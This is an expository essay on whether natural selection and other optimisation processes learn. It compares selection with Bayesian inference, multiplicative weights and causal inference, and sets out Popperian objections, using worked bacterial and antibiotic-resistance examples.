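# Whether natural selection and other optimisation processes learn from past success

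## What it would mean for selection to learn from past success

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave. It explains how organisms come to fit their surroundings without a designer. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed over whether it is also a way of learning. In his essay *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, briefly stated the view that it is. He wrote that natural selection follows the rule "keep what works" and called it "inductive natural selection". Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, as when a doctor who has seen a drug clear a hundred infections expects it to clear the next.

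Yudkowsky made the remark about evolution as one step in his answer to people who held that a mind sealed off from the outside world could not improve itself. They relied on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A closed system running on fixed rules cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, because the original program is enough to produce everything that follows from it. They inferred that such a system could not raise its abilities either.

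Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment. A program of about 400 bits simulates a universe in which life evolves, becomes intelligent and builds a civilisation that spans galaxies and knows a great deal of mathematics. Nothing has entered from outside, so the mathematics must have come from within. He traces each mathematical belief back to a mind that observed an event, such as the output of a calculator, and revised its opinions using a rule it already had about what such an event would mean. A mind can change its rules of learning, but only by applying rules it already has. The chain goes back to the first intelligent beings, who notice that ordinary arithmetic has never produced a contradiction and conclude that it probably never will. Natural selection gave them that habit of thought, and natural selection follows from the simulated physics. He concludes that everything the civilisation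 believes about mathematics "is really just induction in one form or another".

The conclusion holds at every stage only if evolution is itself inductive, as well as producing creatures that make inductions. The essay contains no separate argument for this. If keeping what works is not induction, then the inductive chain begins with the first minds, and a different kind of process came before it.

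Others had earlier made a similar but broader claim. The psychologist Donald Campbell described knowledge as growing through blind variation and selective retention: trials arise without foreknowledge of which will succeed, and the successful ones are kept. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, quotes him as calling this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements". Bickhard and Campbell (2003) give a reason for this view in *Variations in Variation and Selection*. Suppose that a process regularly meets some requirement that nothing else forces it to meet. Without selection, it must have done so by luck or with prior guidance. Luck is a poor explanation of a regularity, and the guidance must itself be explained by luck or earlier selection. Their argument concerns the fit between an organism and its surroundings, and leaves open whether a good fit amounts to a conclusion about those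 surroundings.

### Selection and optimisation

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic are a simple example. A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and dividing in two. Sometimes the copy contains an error, called a mutation, which the daughter cells inherit. Suppose one cell in a dish of a million has a mutation that lets it withstand the antibiotic. When the drug is added, most cells die or fail to divide, while the resistant cell multiplies until its descendants fill the dish. The population has changed because its members differed, not because any individual bacterium became better at surviving.

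The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements for natural selection to three: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry reviews this list and the many objections to it. The dish of bacteria meets all three requirements, none of which involves a goal or a prediction.

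Fitness is the expected number of offspring of a variant in a given environment. Because the number is an expected one, resistance is still the fitter variant in the presence of the drug even if a particular resistant cell gets washed down the sink and leaves no descendants. This definition also gives some content to Herbert Spencer's phrase "the survival of the fittest", which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of fitness. If "the fittest" only meant whichever organisms survived, the phrase would be true of any outcome. Fitness also depends on the environment, so the same mutation may be useless or a burden where there is no antibiotic.

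Natural selection is one example of an optimisation process, which is any process that reliably moves a system towards outcomes ranking high on some criterion, with or without a mind behind it. Yudkowsky recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he had once seen a dichotomy between the blindness of natural selection and the foresight of intelligence, and that grasping this more general notion changed his mind. In *Optimization*, another essay from the same period, he proposed a way to measure the power of such a process. Count all the possible states, count those that rank at least as high as the state the process reached, and take

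power in bits = log₂ (all states ÷ states at least as good).

A process has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation if only one possible state in a million is as good as the outcome. In the dish, the possible states are the original cells and the criterion is resistance. A cell picked at random from the originals would have a one-in-a-million chance of being resistant, so a process that reliably ends with a resistant cell has exerted about 20 bits.

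This measure depends only on how good the outcome is, not on how the process reached it. A search that tried every possibility in a fixed order would find the best one and get the highest possible score, even though no trial influenced the next. Yudkowsky suggests dividing the score by the resources spent, and on that basis he calls evolution "stupid by human standards". Selection also does not always optimise. He mentions cases in which one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first, so the population cycles without moving up any ranking. That selection often optimises therefore does not settle whether it learns.

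### What "blind" means

Blind variation means that new variants arise without regard to whether they would help. Some variants can still be more probable than others, just as a loaded die can land on six more often regardless of what anyone has bet.

Biologists often say "random" where Campbell said "blind", but "random" has two senses that writers tend to confuse. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* (2026), a review article, separates them. Mutations are random with respect to fitness if they occur regardless of their benefit, which is the meaning evolutionary biologists accept. They would be random in the other sense if they fell evenly across the genome, which they do not. Even if copying errors were a hundred times as common in one bacterial gene as in another, the variation would still be blind as long as the usefulness of a change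 did not affect how often it occurred.

If a bacterium responded to an antibiotic by producing the very mutation it needed, biologists would call the response Lamarckian. *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* (2023) gives the contrast with Lamarckian mutation as one of the standard definitions of random mutation. Starved microbes mutate faster, but *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* includes an argument that this does not show their mutations to be guided. A higher mutation rate produces more harmful mutations as well as more useful ones.

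In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Simonton (2022), who applies Campbell's theory to human creativity, makes the distinction precise. He gives each idea two numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, the probability that it occurs to someone at the start, and *v*, how much that person already knows about its usefulness. An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is near zero, whatever the value of *p*. The first idea that comes to mind may therefore be a blind trial, and if it works, it was a lucky guess. Simonton concedes that he had earlier equated blind variations with random ones, which Campbell never did. He contrasts blind trials with numerical procedures that start from a rough value and repeatedly correct it using the error left by the last attempt. Those attempts are not blind, because each is designed to improve on the one before.

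### Four tests

"Learning from past success" can mean at least four things, and a process may do some of them without the others.

*Retention* is the weakest sense, in which the process keeps and copies the variants that did well. Michael Baym and colleagues made retention visible with a dish, 120 by 60 centimetres, that has bands of increasing antibiotic under a soft layer in which bacteria can swim. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* (2024) describes how the bacteria start in a band with no drug and, when they have used up the food there, resistant mutants spread into the next band. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* (2024) reports a run with *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, and the antibiotic ampicillin. The lowest dose was 4.8 micrograms per millilitre, twice what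 it takes to stop the ancestral strain, and each further band held five times as much as the one before. Within nine days bacteria had reached the strongest band, at 600 micrograms per millilitre. The researchers tested 279 samples from across the plate and found that resistance had risen more than 400-fold.

Retention requires copying. Bickhard and Campbell point out that loose gravel collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres throw the stones about until they land where no tyre reaches them. They count this as variation and selection in a broad sense. But the stones at the edge do not produce more stones, so the gravel lacks the retention that the bacteria have.

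*Reweighting* adds a quantity. Each variant's share of the population changes in proportion to how well it did, according to a rule known as the replicator equation:

next share = present share × fitness ÷ mean fitness.

Suppose that, in the presence of the drug, a resistant cell leaves two offspring on average and a susceptible cell leaves half of one. If one cell in a million is resistant, mean fitness is almost exactly 0.5, so the resistant share rises to four in a million after one generation. After ten generations, ignoring new mutations, the resistant cell has 1,024 descendants and the other 999,999 cells have about 977 in total. Resistant cells now make up just over half of the population.

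A process can retain successes without reweighting. A technician who picks one surviving colony, throws away the rest and starts a fresh culture has kept a success, but a colony that grew twice as fast as its neighbour was no more likely to be picked. Reweighting also does not always produce a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses populations in which each of two types spreads when it is rarer. Fitness then depends on the current mix, and the two types can settle at equal shares.

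*Generalisation* means that what the process kept also does well in cases that played no part in the selection. The bacteria from the ampicillin plate did this to a modest degree. Their measured resistance exceeded 1,000 micrograms per millilitre, although no band on the plate had held more than 600, so they could withstand doses that none of their ancestors had met. Resistance to a different drug is a harder test. In *Experimental evolution under colistin selection increases colistin minimum inhibitory concentration* (2026), *E. coli* that evolved on the antibiotic colistin became more resistant to it, with no detectable change in resistance to other drugs. Some carry-over is plausible for other combinations of drugs. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2025) compares strains that evolved on three antibiotics and identifies 22 places on the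 chromosome that all of them had in common, including genes that regulate the pumping of drugs out of the cell. However, a common set of genes is weaker evidence than survival in a drug the strain has never encountered.

*Informed variation* means that past success changes which new variants come up for trial. People routinely choose what to try in this way. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, observes that he approaches practical problems with some expectation of what will work, because he remembers earlier successes and failures. Like Campbell, he postulates that all such foresight goes back to earlier rounds of blind trial and retention.

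A population of bacteria can retain a useful mutation without becoming more likely to produce another. Suppose copying errors alter a gene for a drug pump once in a million divisions and a gene for the cell wall once in ten million, and either change helps cells survive an antibiotic. The drug kills every cell except a few with altered pumps, and their descendants inherit the alteration. When those descendants divide, errors still alter the cell-wall gene once in ten million divisions, as they did before exposure to the drug.

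This failure is easy to overlook because retention does change where new variants start. The bacteria that entered the strongest band of the ampicillin plate descended from survivors of the weaker bands, so a mutation that would have been too little for the original strain could be enough when added to what they had inherited. Blind changes can add up to a large effect in this way. Variation is informed only if earlier success also changes the proportions in which different mutations or other changes arise.

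### Four views

Those who regard selection as a form of statistical inference care most about reweighting, because the replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. In their view, the fitness of resistant bacteria corresponds to evidence, and the changing population shares correspond to changing degrees of belief.

Other writers hold that selection only removes failures. They accept that it passes the test of retention but deny that this amounts to induction. The susceptible bacteria died and the resistant ones survived, but on this view nothing in the dish made an inference about the next drug.

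The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats evolution as a restricted form of learning and asks what mutation and selection can achieve with a feasible number of organisms and generations. The test of such learning is generalisation. For example, a bacterium that has evolved a rule for when to switch on its drug pumps must also respond well to new conditions, provided they come from the same source as the old ones.

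Another view holds that evolution learns by changing how offspring vary, which requires past success to inform variation. The bacterium with fixed error rates does not meet this requirement, but heritable genes also influence which differences appear among an organism's descendants. If selection acts on these genes, a lineage might come to produce more of the kinds of variant that helped its ancestors, even though each mutation remained blind.

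## The view that selection is a form of statistical inference

The case for calling selection a form of inference begins with Bayes' rule. For each of several rival hypotheses, the rule uses a *prior*, which is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence, and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The new probability is the *posterior*:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ probability of the evidence.

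In Bayes' rule, the probability of the evidence is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. In the replicator equation, a type's present share corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, mean fitness to the probability of the evidence, and its share at the next step to the posterior.

Suppose a dish holds 1,000 bacteria of three strains. Strain A has 500 cells that leave one offspring each, strain B has 300 that leave two, and strain C has 200 that leave four. The next generation has 500 + 600 + 800 = 1,900 cells, so mean fitness is 1.9 and strain C's share rises from 0.2 to 800 ÷ 1,900, or 0.421.

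Suppose a bag holds ten coins. Five are type A and land heads 20 per cent of the time, three are type B and land heads 40 per cent of the time, and two are type C and land heads 80 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets heads. The probability of heads was 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the probability that the coin is type C rises from 0.2 to 0.16 ÷ 0.38, which is again 0.421.

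| Type | Share or prior | Fitness | Likelihood | Next share or posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 |

The results agree because each fitness is five times the matching likelihood, and a factor common to all types cancels in the division. After a second generation with the same fitnesses, strain C's share is 0.653, which is also the probability that the coin is type C after a second toss lands heads.

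Shalizi noticed the match in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), and Harper noticed it independently in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2010). *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (John Campbell, 2016, not the psychologist Donald Campbell) describes a forerunner of the idea, a device that Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, showed the Royal Society in 1877. Beads in a top compartment stood for the parents' traits. They fell past a divider shaped like the fitness curve, which hid the beads that did not survive, and the remaining beads formed the next generation's distribution. Statisticians have since used the device to teach Bayes' rule.

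The identity also shows that selection cannot introduce a new strain by itself. A strain D that would leave 40 offspring per cell but is absent from the dish has a next share of 0 × 40 ÷ 1.9 = 0, and its share stays at zero in every later generation. If D had started with one cell in a million, its share would have risen about twentyfold in a single generation. Likewise, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, so reweighting cannot introduce a new hypothesis.

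### Whether the same equation means the same process

Campbell argues that selection is Bayesian inference because it involves a Bayesian update, and any process that involves one is Bayesian inference by definition. He regards the belief that only humans make inferences as a prejudice.

Shalizi wrote that "Bayesian updating also follows the replicator equation" and called it an especially simple case. Harper likewise treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the equation. In the replicator equation, a type's fitness may depend on which other types are around, as when each of two types spreads while it is rare. Likelihoods do not depend on the mix of types. A type C coin, for example, lands heads 80 per cent of the time however many such coins are in the bag.

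Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, takes this to mean that the analogy holds in only one direction. The replicator equation describes the relative shares of any quantities that grow in proportion to their present size, and many such cases involve no inference. Suppose a saver has 50, 30 and 20 per cent of her money in three funds, which then grow by factors of 1, 2 and 4. The funds then hold 26.3, 31.6 and 42.1 per cent of her money. Few people would say that the money had made an inference. The example defeats Campbell's argument from definition, unless he accepts that the growth of the savings is also inference.

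Harper goes beyond matching terms by analysing populations that return to a stable mix of types after a small disturbance. He measures how far the present mix is from the stable one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If two types settle at equal shares, the divergence is 0.32 bits when the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, 0.13 bits at 70 and 30, and zero at 50 and 50. Harper proves that near the stable mix, selection reduces the divergence every generation, much as a Bayesian's probabilities move towards the truth. But the "truth" here is only the mix at which the population settles, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also gets steadily closer to where it will stop. To count as inference, selection would have to bring the population closer to some fact about its surroundings.

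### Fitness as evidence about causes

Frank and Fox (2020), in *The Inductive Theory of Natural Selection*, suggest that natural selection infers which characters help their bearers reproduce. They call trial-and-error learning the essence of natural selection, and write that selection "inductively assigns the likely causes of improved fitness" to the characters associated with reproductive success. In their mathematics, the change selection makes in a character's average value equals the covariance between that character and relative fitness, which measures how the two vary together.

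In the dish of three strains, suppose that B and C have a protective capsule and A does not. Half of the cells have capsules at first, and 73.7 per cent have them a generation later. The covariance between having a capsule and relative fitness is 0.237, which equals the increase in the proportion of cells with capsules. The population has "assigned" success to capsules in the sense that capsules have become more common.

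However, the rule does not distinguish characters that cause success from those that merely accompany it. If B and C also had a harmless surface protein that A lacked, the protein would spread just as fast as the capsule. Frank and Fox preface their statement with "roughly speaking" and refer to characters that are correlated with success, and the equation supports no stronger claim. A biologist could test the two characters separately in an experiment, but selection can favour the capsule over the protein only if some cells have one without the other.

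Frank does not think the link with Bayes is useful. Campbell quotes Frank's 2012 remark that the analogy had never developed into a framework that helped much in understanding selection.

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, set out to supply such a framework. They object that fitness is circular if it means the number of offspring a type actually leaves, and that such a definition counts lucky organisms as fit. The expected number of offspring allows for luck, but it does not say what makes the number high. Their answer is to define the fitness of a type, in each state the environment can be in, as a likelihood:

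fitness = α × probability of that state, given the type.

The factor α is the same for all types and sets how many offspring the state allows. The probability describes how heavily a bacterium's body is committed to each state, not a forecast that the bacterium makes. A strain built mainly for wet soil does well in wet seasons and badly in dry ones, as if it had bet heavily on rain.

Suppose α is 5, 60 per cent of seasons are wet, and strains A, B and C put probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on a wet season. Their fitnesses in wet seasons are then 1, 2 and 4, as before. Their probabilities for a dry season are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so their fitnesses in dry seasons are 4, 3 and 1. Because growth multiplies from one season to the next, the strain with the highest geometric mean fitness wins in the long run. The geometric means are about 1.74 for A, 2.35 for B and 2.30 for C, so B eventually takes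 over, although it is not the fittest strain in either kind of season.

Bettencourt and colleagues show why this happens. A type's long-run growth rate equals the logarithm of α, minus the unpredictability of the environment, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real frequencies of the environment's states and the type's probabilities for those states. The first two terms are the same for every type, so the type with the smallest divergence grows fastest. This is the best reason to call selection an inference, because the types that spread are those whose probabilities best match the real frequencies.

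A strain's probabilities for wet and dry seasons must add up to one, so a strain that beats a rival in one must lose to it in the other. The definition therefore doesn't fit a mutant that leaves twice as many offspring as its rival in every season, unless one invents a further state that never occurs. Yet one would expect selection to favour such mutants. The definition may also still be circular. In one example, about workers switching between two tasks, Bettencourt and colleagues obtain the probabilities by rescaling the payoffs. To avoid circularity, one would have to work out the probabilities from the organism's build, without first counting its offspring. Bettencourt and colleagues also say that the match with Bayes is exact only for asexual organisms with one copy of each gene.

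A population may have no type that fits its environment exactly. Shalizi studied the corresponding problem for Bayesian learners, in which every available hypothesis is false. Under his assumptions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses that diverge least from the real source of the data. In one of his examples, the source emits 1s in blocks of even length, separated by any number of 0s. Each hypothesis predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of earlier symbols, and none can express the rule about even blocks. The learner's predictions still converge on the correct probabilities, although it always assigns some probability to an isolated 1. By analogy, a population could become well suited to an environment without containing any type that captures the real pattern. However, the example requires infinitely many hypotheses with longer and longer memories, all present from the start,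 and no population has such a range of types. Shalizi's results also assume that a hypothesis's average performance settles down over time, and sceptics question whether a similar assumption is justified for selection.

### Sexual populations and multiplicative weights

The strains in the dish copied all their genes together, but sex breaks up combinations of genes and makes new ones, so a successful combination does not simply take a larger share of the next generation. To extend the statistical view to species that reproduce sexually, several computer scientists used an algorithm for making repeated choices.

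The multiplicative weights algorithm is a method for deciding how much to rely on each of several experts. As Papadimitriou (2014) describes it, the algorithm starts by giving every expert the same weight. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by 1 + ε × gain, where the gain is how well that expert did and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If two experts start at 0.5 each, ε is 0.1, and one gains 1 while the other gains nothing, the weights become 0.524 and 0.476. Researchers in several fields have discovered the method independently, according to IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014).

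As ε grows, the 1 in the formula matters less, and in the limit the algorithm multiplies each weight by the gain itself. *Making the most of potential* points out that this version is exactly the replicator equation. An asexual population therefore already follows multiplicative weights, with each complete set of genes as an expert.

In *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues claim a similar result for sexual populations. They treat each gene as a player in a repeated game, with the gene's different versions, called alleles, as the player's options. The frequency of an allele in the population is the probability that the player chooses it. All the players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism. Genes don't literally choose anything, but this description lets the researchers apply theorems about games.

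The central idea is that under sexual reproduction, an allele succeeds by doing well on average across the other alleles it is combined with. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives an example with two genes, one with three alleles and the other with two. The second and third columns of the table show the fitness of each combination.

| Allele and its share | With b₁ (share 0.4) | With b₂ (share 0.6) | Average |
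|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (0.25) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| a₂ (0.25) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| a₃ (0.5) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The mean fitness of the whole population is 1.005. Each allele's next share is its present share times its average fitness, divided by 1.005, which gives 0.174, 0.328 and 0.498. This is the replicator equation again, applied to alleles instead of whole organisms.

The theorem concerns weak selection, in which all combinations have nearly the same fitness. Every fitness lies between 1 − *s* and 1 + *s* for some small number *s*, so it equals 1 + *s* × *d* for some *d* between −1 and 1. An allele's average fitness is therefore 1 + *s* × its average *d*. The algorithm multiplies a weight by the same factor, with ε in place of *s* and the gain in place of the average *d*. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), the earlier version of the argument,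 proves the result in a few lines.

#### What the regret guarantee promises

The match matters because the algorithm comes with a guarantee about regret. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout. For a population in which selection acts before the genes recombine, Meir and Parkes state the guarantee as

average fitness ≥ average fitness of any one allele − *s*² − ln(*n*) ÷ *T*,

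where *n* is the number of alleles of the gene and *T* is the number of generations. With ten alleles and *s* = 0.01, the population's average over 10,000 generations falls short of the best allele's average by no more than about 0.0003. Over 100 generations the permitted shortfall is about 0.023. That is more than the largest possible difference between two fitnesses, which is 0.02, so at that point the formula promises nothing.

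The comparison looks at one gene at a time and takes the history of the other genes as given. Suppose the combination a₁b₁ has a fitness of 1.01, a₂b₂ has 1.00, and the two mixed combinations have 0.99. If a₁ and b₁ each start at a tenth of the population, a₁ is usually paired with b₂ and has an average fitness of 0.992, while a₂ has 0.999. The same holds for b₁ and b₂. Selection therefore removes a₁ and b₁, and the population ends up with the second-best combination. There is no lasting regret for either gene, because changing one allele without the other would lower fitness.

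Meir and Parkes conclude that the guarantee allows an outcome as bad as the worst local maximum, meaning the worst combination that no single change of allele could improve. In their simulations, which used random fitness tables for one gene with eight alleles and another with five, most populations did not reach the best combination. They add that low regret follows automatically once a population settles at any local maximum, so it is not a separate effect of sex.

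Meir and Parkes also found a gap in the 2014 proof, which assumes that the alleles of different genes stay statistically independent. One generation of selection is enough to break this independence. In the table's example, with ordinary recombination, the combination a₁b₁ makes up 0.094 of the next generation, rather than the 0.088 expected under independence. Meir and Parkes repair the result by basing each gene's update on the combinations in which its alleles actually occur. The match then holds for selection of any strength, but it covers only the frequencies of single alleles and does not determine how often each combination occurs.

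The 2012 version argued that sex preserves diversity because there are many equilibria in which a large fraction of the alleles survive. But a population may never reach one of these equilibria. Meir and Parkes cite an earlier proof by the population geneticist Thomas Nagylaki and colleagues that under weak selection a population settles on a single combination. *Game changing mutation* objects that Chastain and colleagues do not show that the process converges or that fitness rises steadily. The earlier proof establishes convergence under weak selection, but the objection about fitness stands.

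The model contains no mutation, so an allele that starts at zero stays there, as strain D did. The best allele in hindsight is therefore only the best of those the population had at the start.

### What mutation adds

Mutation can give strain D a share above zero, and Bayes' rule by itself has no corresponding step. If one in a hundred of strain C's offspring is a D, and selection has raised C's share to 0.421, mutation gives D a share of about 0.004, which selection can then increase.

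Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that selection followed by mutation has exactly the same form as the calculation statisticians use to make a prediction with a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes something that changes unseen while giving off signals, such as a ship that moves in fog and occasionally shows up on radar. The navigator first uses Bayes' rule to revise the ship's probable position in light of the latest signal. She then spreads out the probabilities to allow for the ship's movement before the next signal, and the result is the prediction. Selection corresponds to the revision, and mutation to the spreading out.

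Iacovacci treats mutation as the point at which the Bayesian analogy fails, and he cites Akyıldız in support. But Akyıldız describes selection and mutation together as dynamic Bayesian updating, and selection remains an exact Bayesian step within that process. Mutation only rules out the claim that a whole generation amounts to a single application of Bayes' rule. A deeper difference is that the navigator spreads out her probabilities because the ship moves, whereas mutation spreads out the population's types whether or not the environment has changed. In a constant environment, the population therefore resembles a navigator who keeps allowing for movement while the ship is at anchor.

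Akyıldız doubts that evolution counts as learning, by which he means using data to estimate the fixed quantities in a statistical model. In many models like the navigator's, old signals lose their influence exponentially fast, so the current estimate depends mostly on recent ones. He thinks evolution works more like tracking, in which a population follows its present environment and forgets earlier ones. He says one could still regard the result as tracking even if the mechanisms of mutation evolved. His definition of learning is stricter than one that requires only retention or reweighting. A population that tracks its environment still keeps what worked, at least until the environment changes and something else works better.

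### Mutations as natural experiments

Iacovacci proposes that evolution is better understood as causal inference than as learning. Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on a patient as the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. They can never observe both outcomes in the same patient, so they compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, called controls.

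Bacteria provide very close controls because when a copying error occurs during cell division, the mutant offspring is almost identical to its parent and lives in the same place. Iacovacci treats the mutation as the treatment, the mutant as the treated unit and the parent as the control. The effect of the mutation is the offspring's fitness minus the parent's, both measured over the same period from the offspring's birth. If the parent would leave 2 offspring in that period and the mutant 2.2, the effect is +0.2. Averaging over many pairs gives the average effect of that mutation.

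Random assignment in a medical trial prevents doctors from reserving the treatment for patients who would have recovered anyway. Blind variation plays the same role in selection. Because mutations arise regardless of need, a difference in success between mutant and parent cannot be put down to useful mutations occurring where they are needed. This blindness makes the comparison fair, even though it is the feature of evolution that looks least like intelligent inquiry.

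The average fitness of a population changes between generations because some parents leave more offspring than others and because some offspring are mutants. Iacovacci's main theorem separates these two causes. In the theorem, *w* is the fitness of a parental type, w̄ is the population's mean fitness, and E is the average over the parental population. The total effect of mutation on the offspring of that type, τ, is the sum, over all possible mutations, of each mutation's probability times its average effect.

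1. A type's share of the offspring is its present share times *w* ÷ w̄.
2. The average fitness of those offspring is *w* + τ.
3. The next generation's mean fitness is therefore E[*w*(*w* + τ)] ÷ w̄, which equals (E[*w*²] + E[*w*τ]) ÷ w̄.
4. Subtract w̄ to get the change. Since E[*w*²] − w̄² is the variance of fitness, Var(*w*), the result is

change in mean fitness = Var(*w*)/w̄ + E[*w*τ]/w̄.

In the dish of three strains, E[*w*²] is 4.9 and w̄² is 3.61, so the variance is 1.29 and the selection term is 1.29 ÷ 1.9 = 0.679. If one offspring in a hundred is a mutant with half its parent's fitness, τ is −0.005 × *w*, and the mutation term is −0.005 × 4.9 ÷ 1.9, or about −0.013. Mean fitness therefore rises from 1.9 to about 2.57. The selection term can never be negative, but the mutation term usually is, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. Mean fitness stops rising when the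 two terms cancel out.

Iacovacci acknowledges that the formula is a known one, the Price equation, a general accounting rule for change in populations, with fitness as the trait. The equation holds whatever causes the change. The causal reading comes from the extra assumptions, which are restrictive. He considers asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, in a static environment, with mutations at single points in the genome. The fitness of one organism must not depend on the mutations of others, although he shows that a weak dependence introduces only a small error. He also assumes an infinite population, which leaves out the chance events that decide the fate of many new mutants. The theory would need to be extended to cover sexual reproduction, changing environments and strong interactions between organisms.

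The static environment matters most for the question of learning. A trial shows whether a mutation helped in the conditions where it occurred. If conditions never change, whatever helped will go on helping. Iacovacci's theorem therefore does not address the test of generalisation, which is whether results carry over to new cases.

His contrast between causal inference and learning is also less sharp than it sounds, because the learning he argues against is Bayesian updating. A hospital that ran trial after trial and adopted each treatment that worked would be learning in an ordinary sense, even if nobody there used Bayes' rule. A population does something similar when a helpful mutation spreads and later mutations build on it. But a hospital also records its failures so that it does not repeat them, whereas a population keeps no record of a harmful mutation that has died out. If that mutation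 occurs once in a million cell divisions, a population of a billion dividing cells will produce it about a thousand times in every generation, however many times it has died out before.

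## The view that selection only removes failures

Selection removes harmful mutations from a population each time they arise, though the population keeps no record of those that have died out. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper hold that selection does nothing else. On their view, mutation supplies everything new, and the process involves no inference from past cases to future ones.

Popper's reason is the problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Seeing white swans, however many, does not prove that all swans are white. Europeans had seen thousands of white swans and were still wrong about the black swans of Australia. One could add the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but the only evidence for that premise is that it has held so far, and relying on that evidence means making the same inference from observed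 cases to unobserved ones.

Vaden Masrani illustrates the logic with swans in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*. If all swans are white, then any swan reported in Austria in 1796 must have been white. Such reports, even taken together, do not entail that all swans are white, but a single true report of a black swan entails that the claim is false. Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. In his account, scientists start with a problem, guess at a solution and try to refute it, and the theories worth keeping are those that survive.

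*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) illustrates this with Mercury, whose orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws. Scientists did not need to observe the mismatch thousands of times before looking for a new theory. Einstein proposed one, and Arthur Eddington's expedition tested it against Newton's by measuring the positions of stars near the sun during an eclipse. For Popper, such a test gives a reason to prefer the surviving theory but does not make it certain or even probable.

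Popper thought that knowledge grew in the same way throughout the living world. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he compared Einstein with an amoeba. Both try out solutions and make errors, but Einstein looks for his errors and can reject a mistaken theory and survive, whereas the amoeba dies with its mistake. On this view, a bacterium's altered drug pump is also a guess, made without surveying earlier antibiotics, at how to survive an antibiotic.

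The comparison with science is loose in one respect, because scientists can find faults in a theory without an experiment, whereas natural selection can act on a mutation only once an organism carries it. Alan Forrester, in *Yudkowsky on Popper*, stresses that Popper saw experiment as only one of the ways people criticise ideas. For example, physicists could see a problem with Newton's theory by comparing it with special relativity. Newton's theory implied that moving a mass changes gravitational forces everywhere at once, but special relativity limits the speed of any influence.

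### Elimination and learning

Selection usually works by degrees, whereas logical refutation is all or nothing. Forrester quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky treats refutation as an extreme case of Bayes' rule. If an observation has a probability of 0.0001 per cent under one theory and 1 per cent under its rivals, it counts against the theory by a factor of 10,000, which is very strong evidence but still a matter of degree. Fitness can also differ by degrees. Suppose 9,999 cells of one strain leave one offspring each, while a single cell of another leaves 10,000. The first strain drops to about half of the population in one generation, but selection has not eliminated it.

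Selection also doesn't always work by removal. If two strains grow in fresh broth with plenty of food, and one divides twice as fast as the other, the faster strain's share rises without any cell dying. The shares change before anything is removed, even though, as a Popperian can point out, the slower strain often disappears once the food runs out.

Selection could still learn even where it works only by removing failures. In the game of twenty questions, each answer only rules possibilities out, yet after twenty yes-or-no answers the player can identify one object from about a million. The dish of bacteria began with one resistant cell in a million. Killing the others created no new kind of cell, but the makeup of the dish now depends on which drug someone poured into it. The Popperians therefore need a further argument to show that this learning, if it is learning, involves no induction.

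### Blind variation as a general account of knowledge

Donald Campbell expanded the comparison between science and evolution into a theory of all knowledge. His 1960 article *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* lists three requirements for gaining knowledge this way, which are a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a means of preserving and reproducing the selected variations. In one of his simplest examples, retold by Nielson and Elton, a single-celled organism called a paramecium bumps into an obstacle, tries one direction after another until it finds a clear path, and follows that path until something blocks it again.

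People and other animals seldom grope about like this. Campbell explained why in *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974), where he described layers of selection nested inside one another. An animal with eyes can detect a wall by looking rather than by walking into it, but the eyes themselves came from blind trial in earlier generations.

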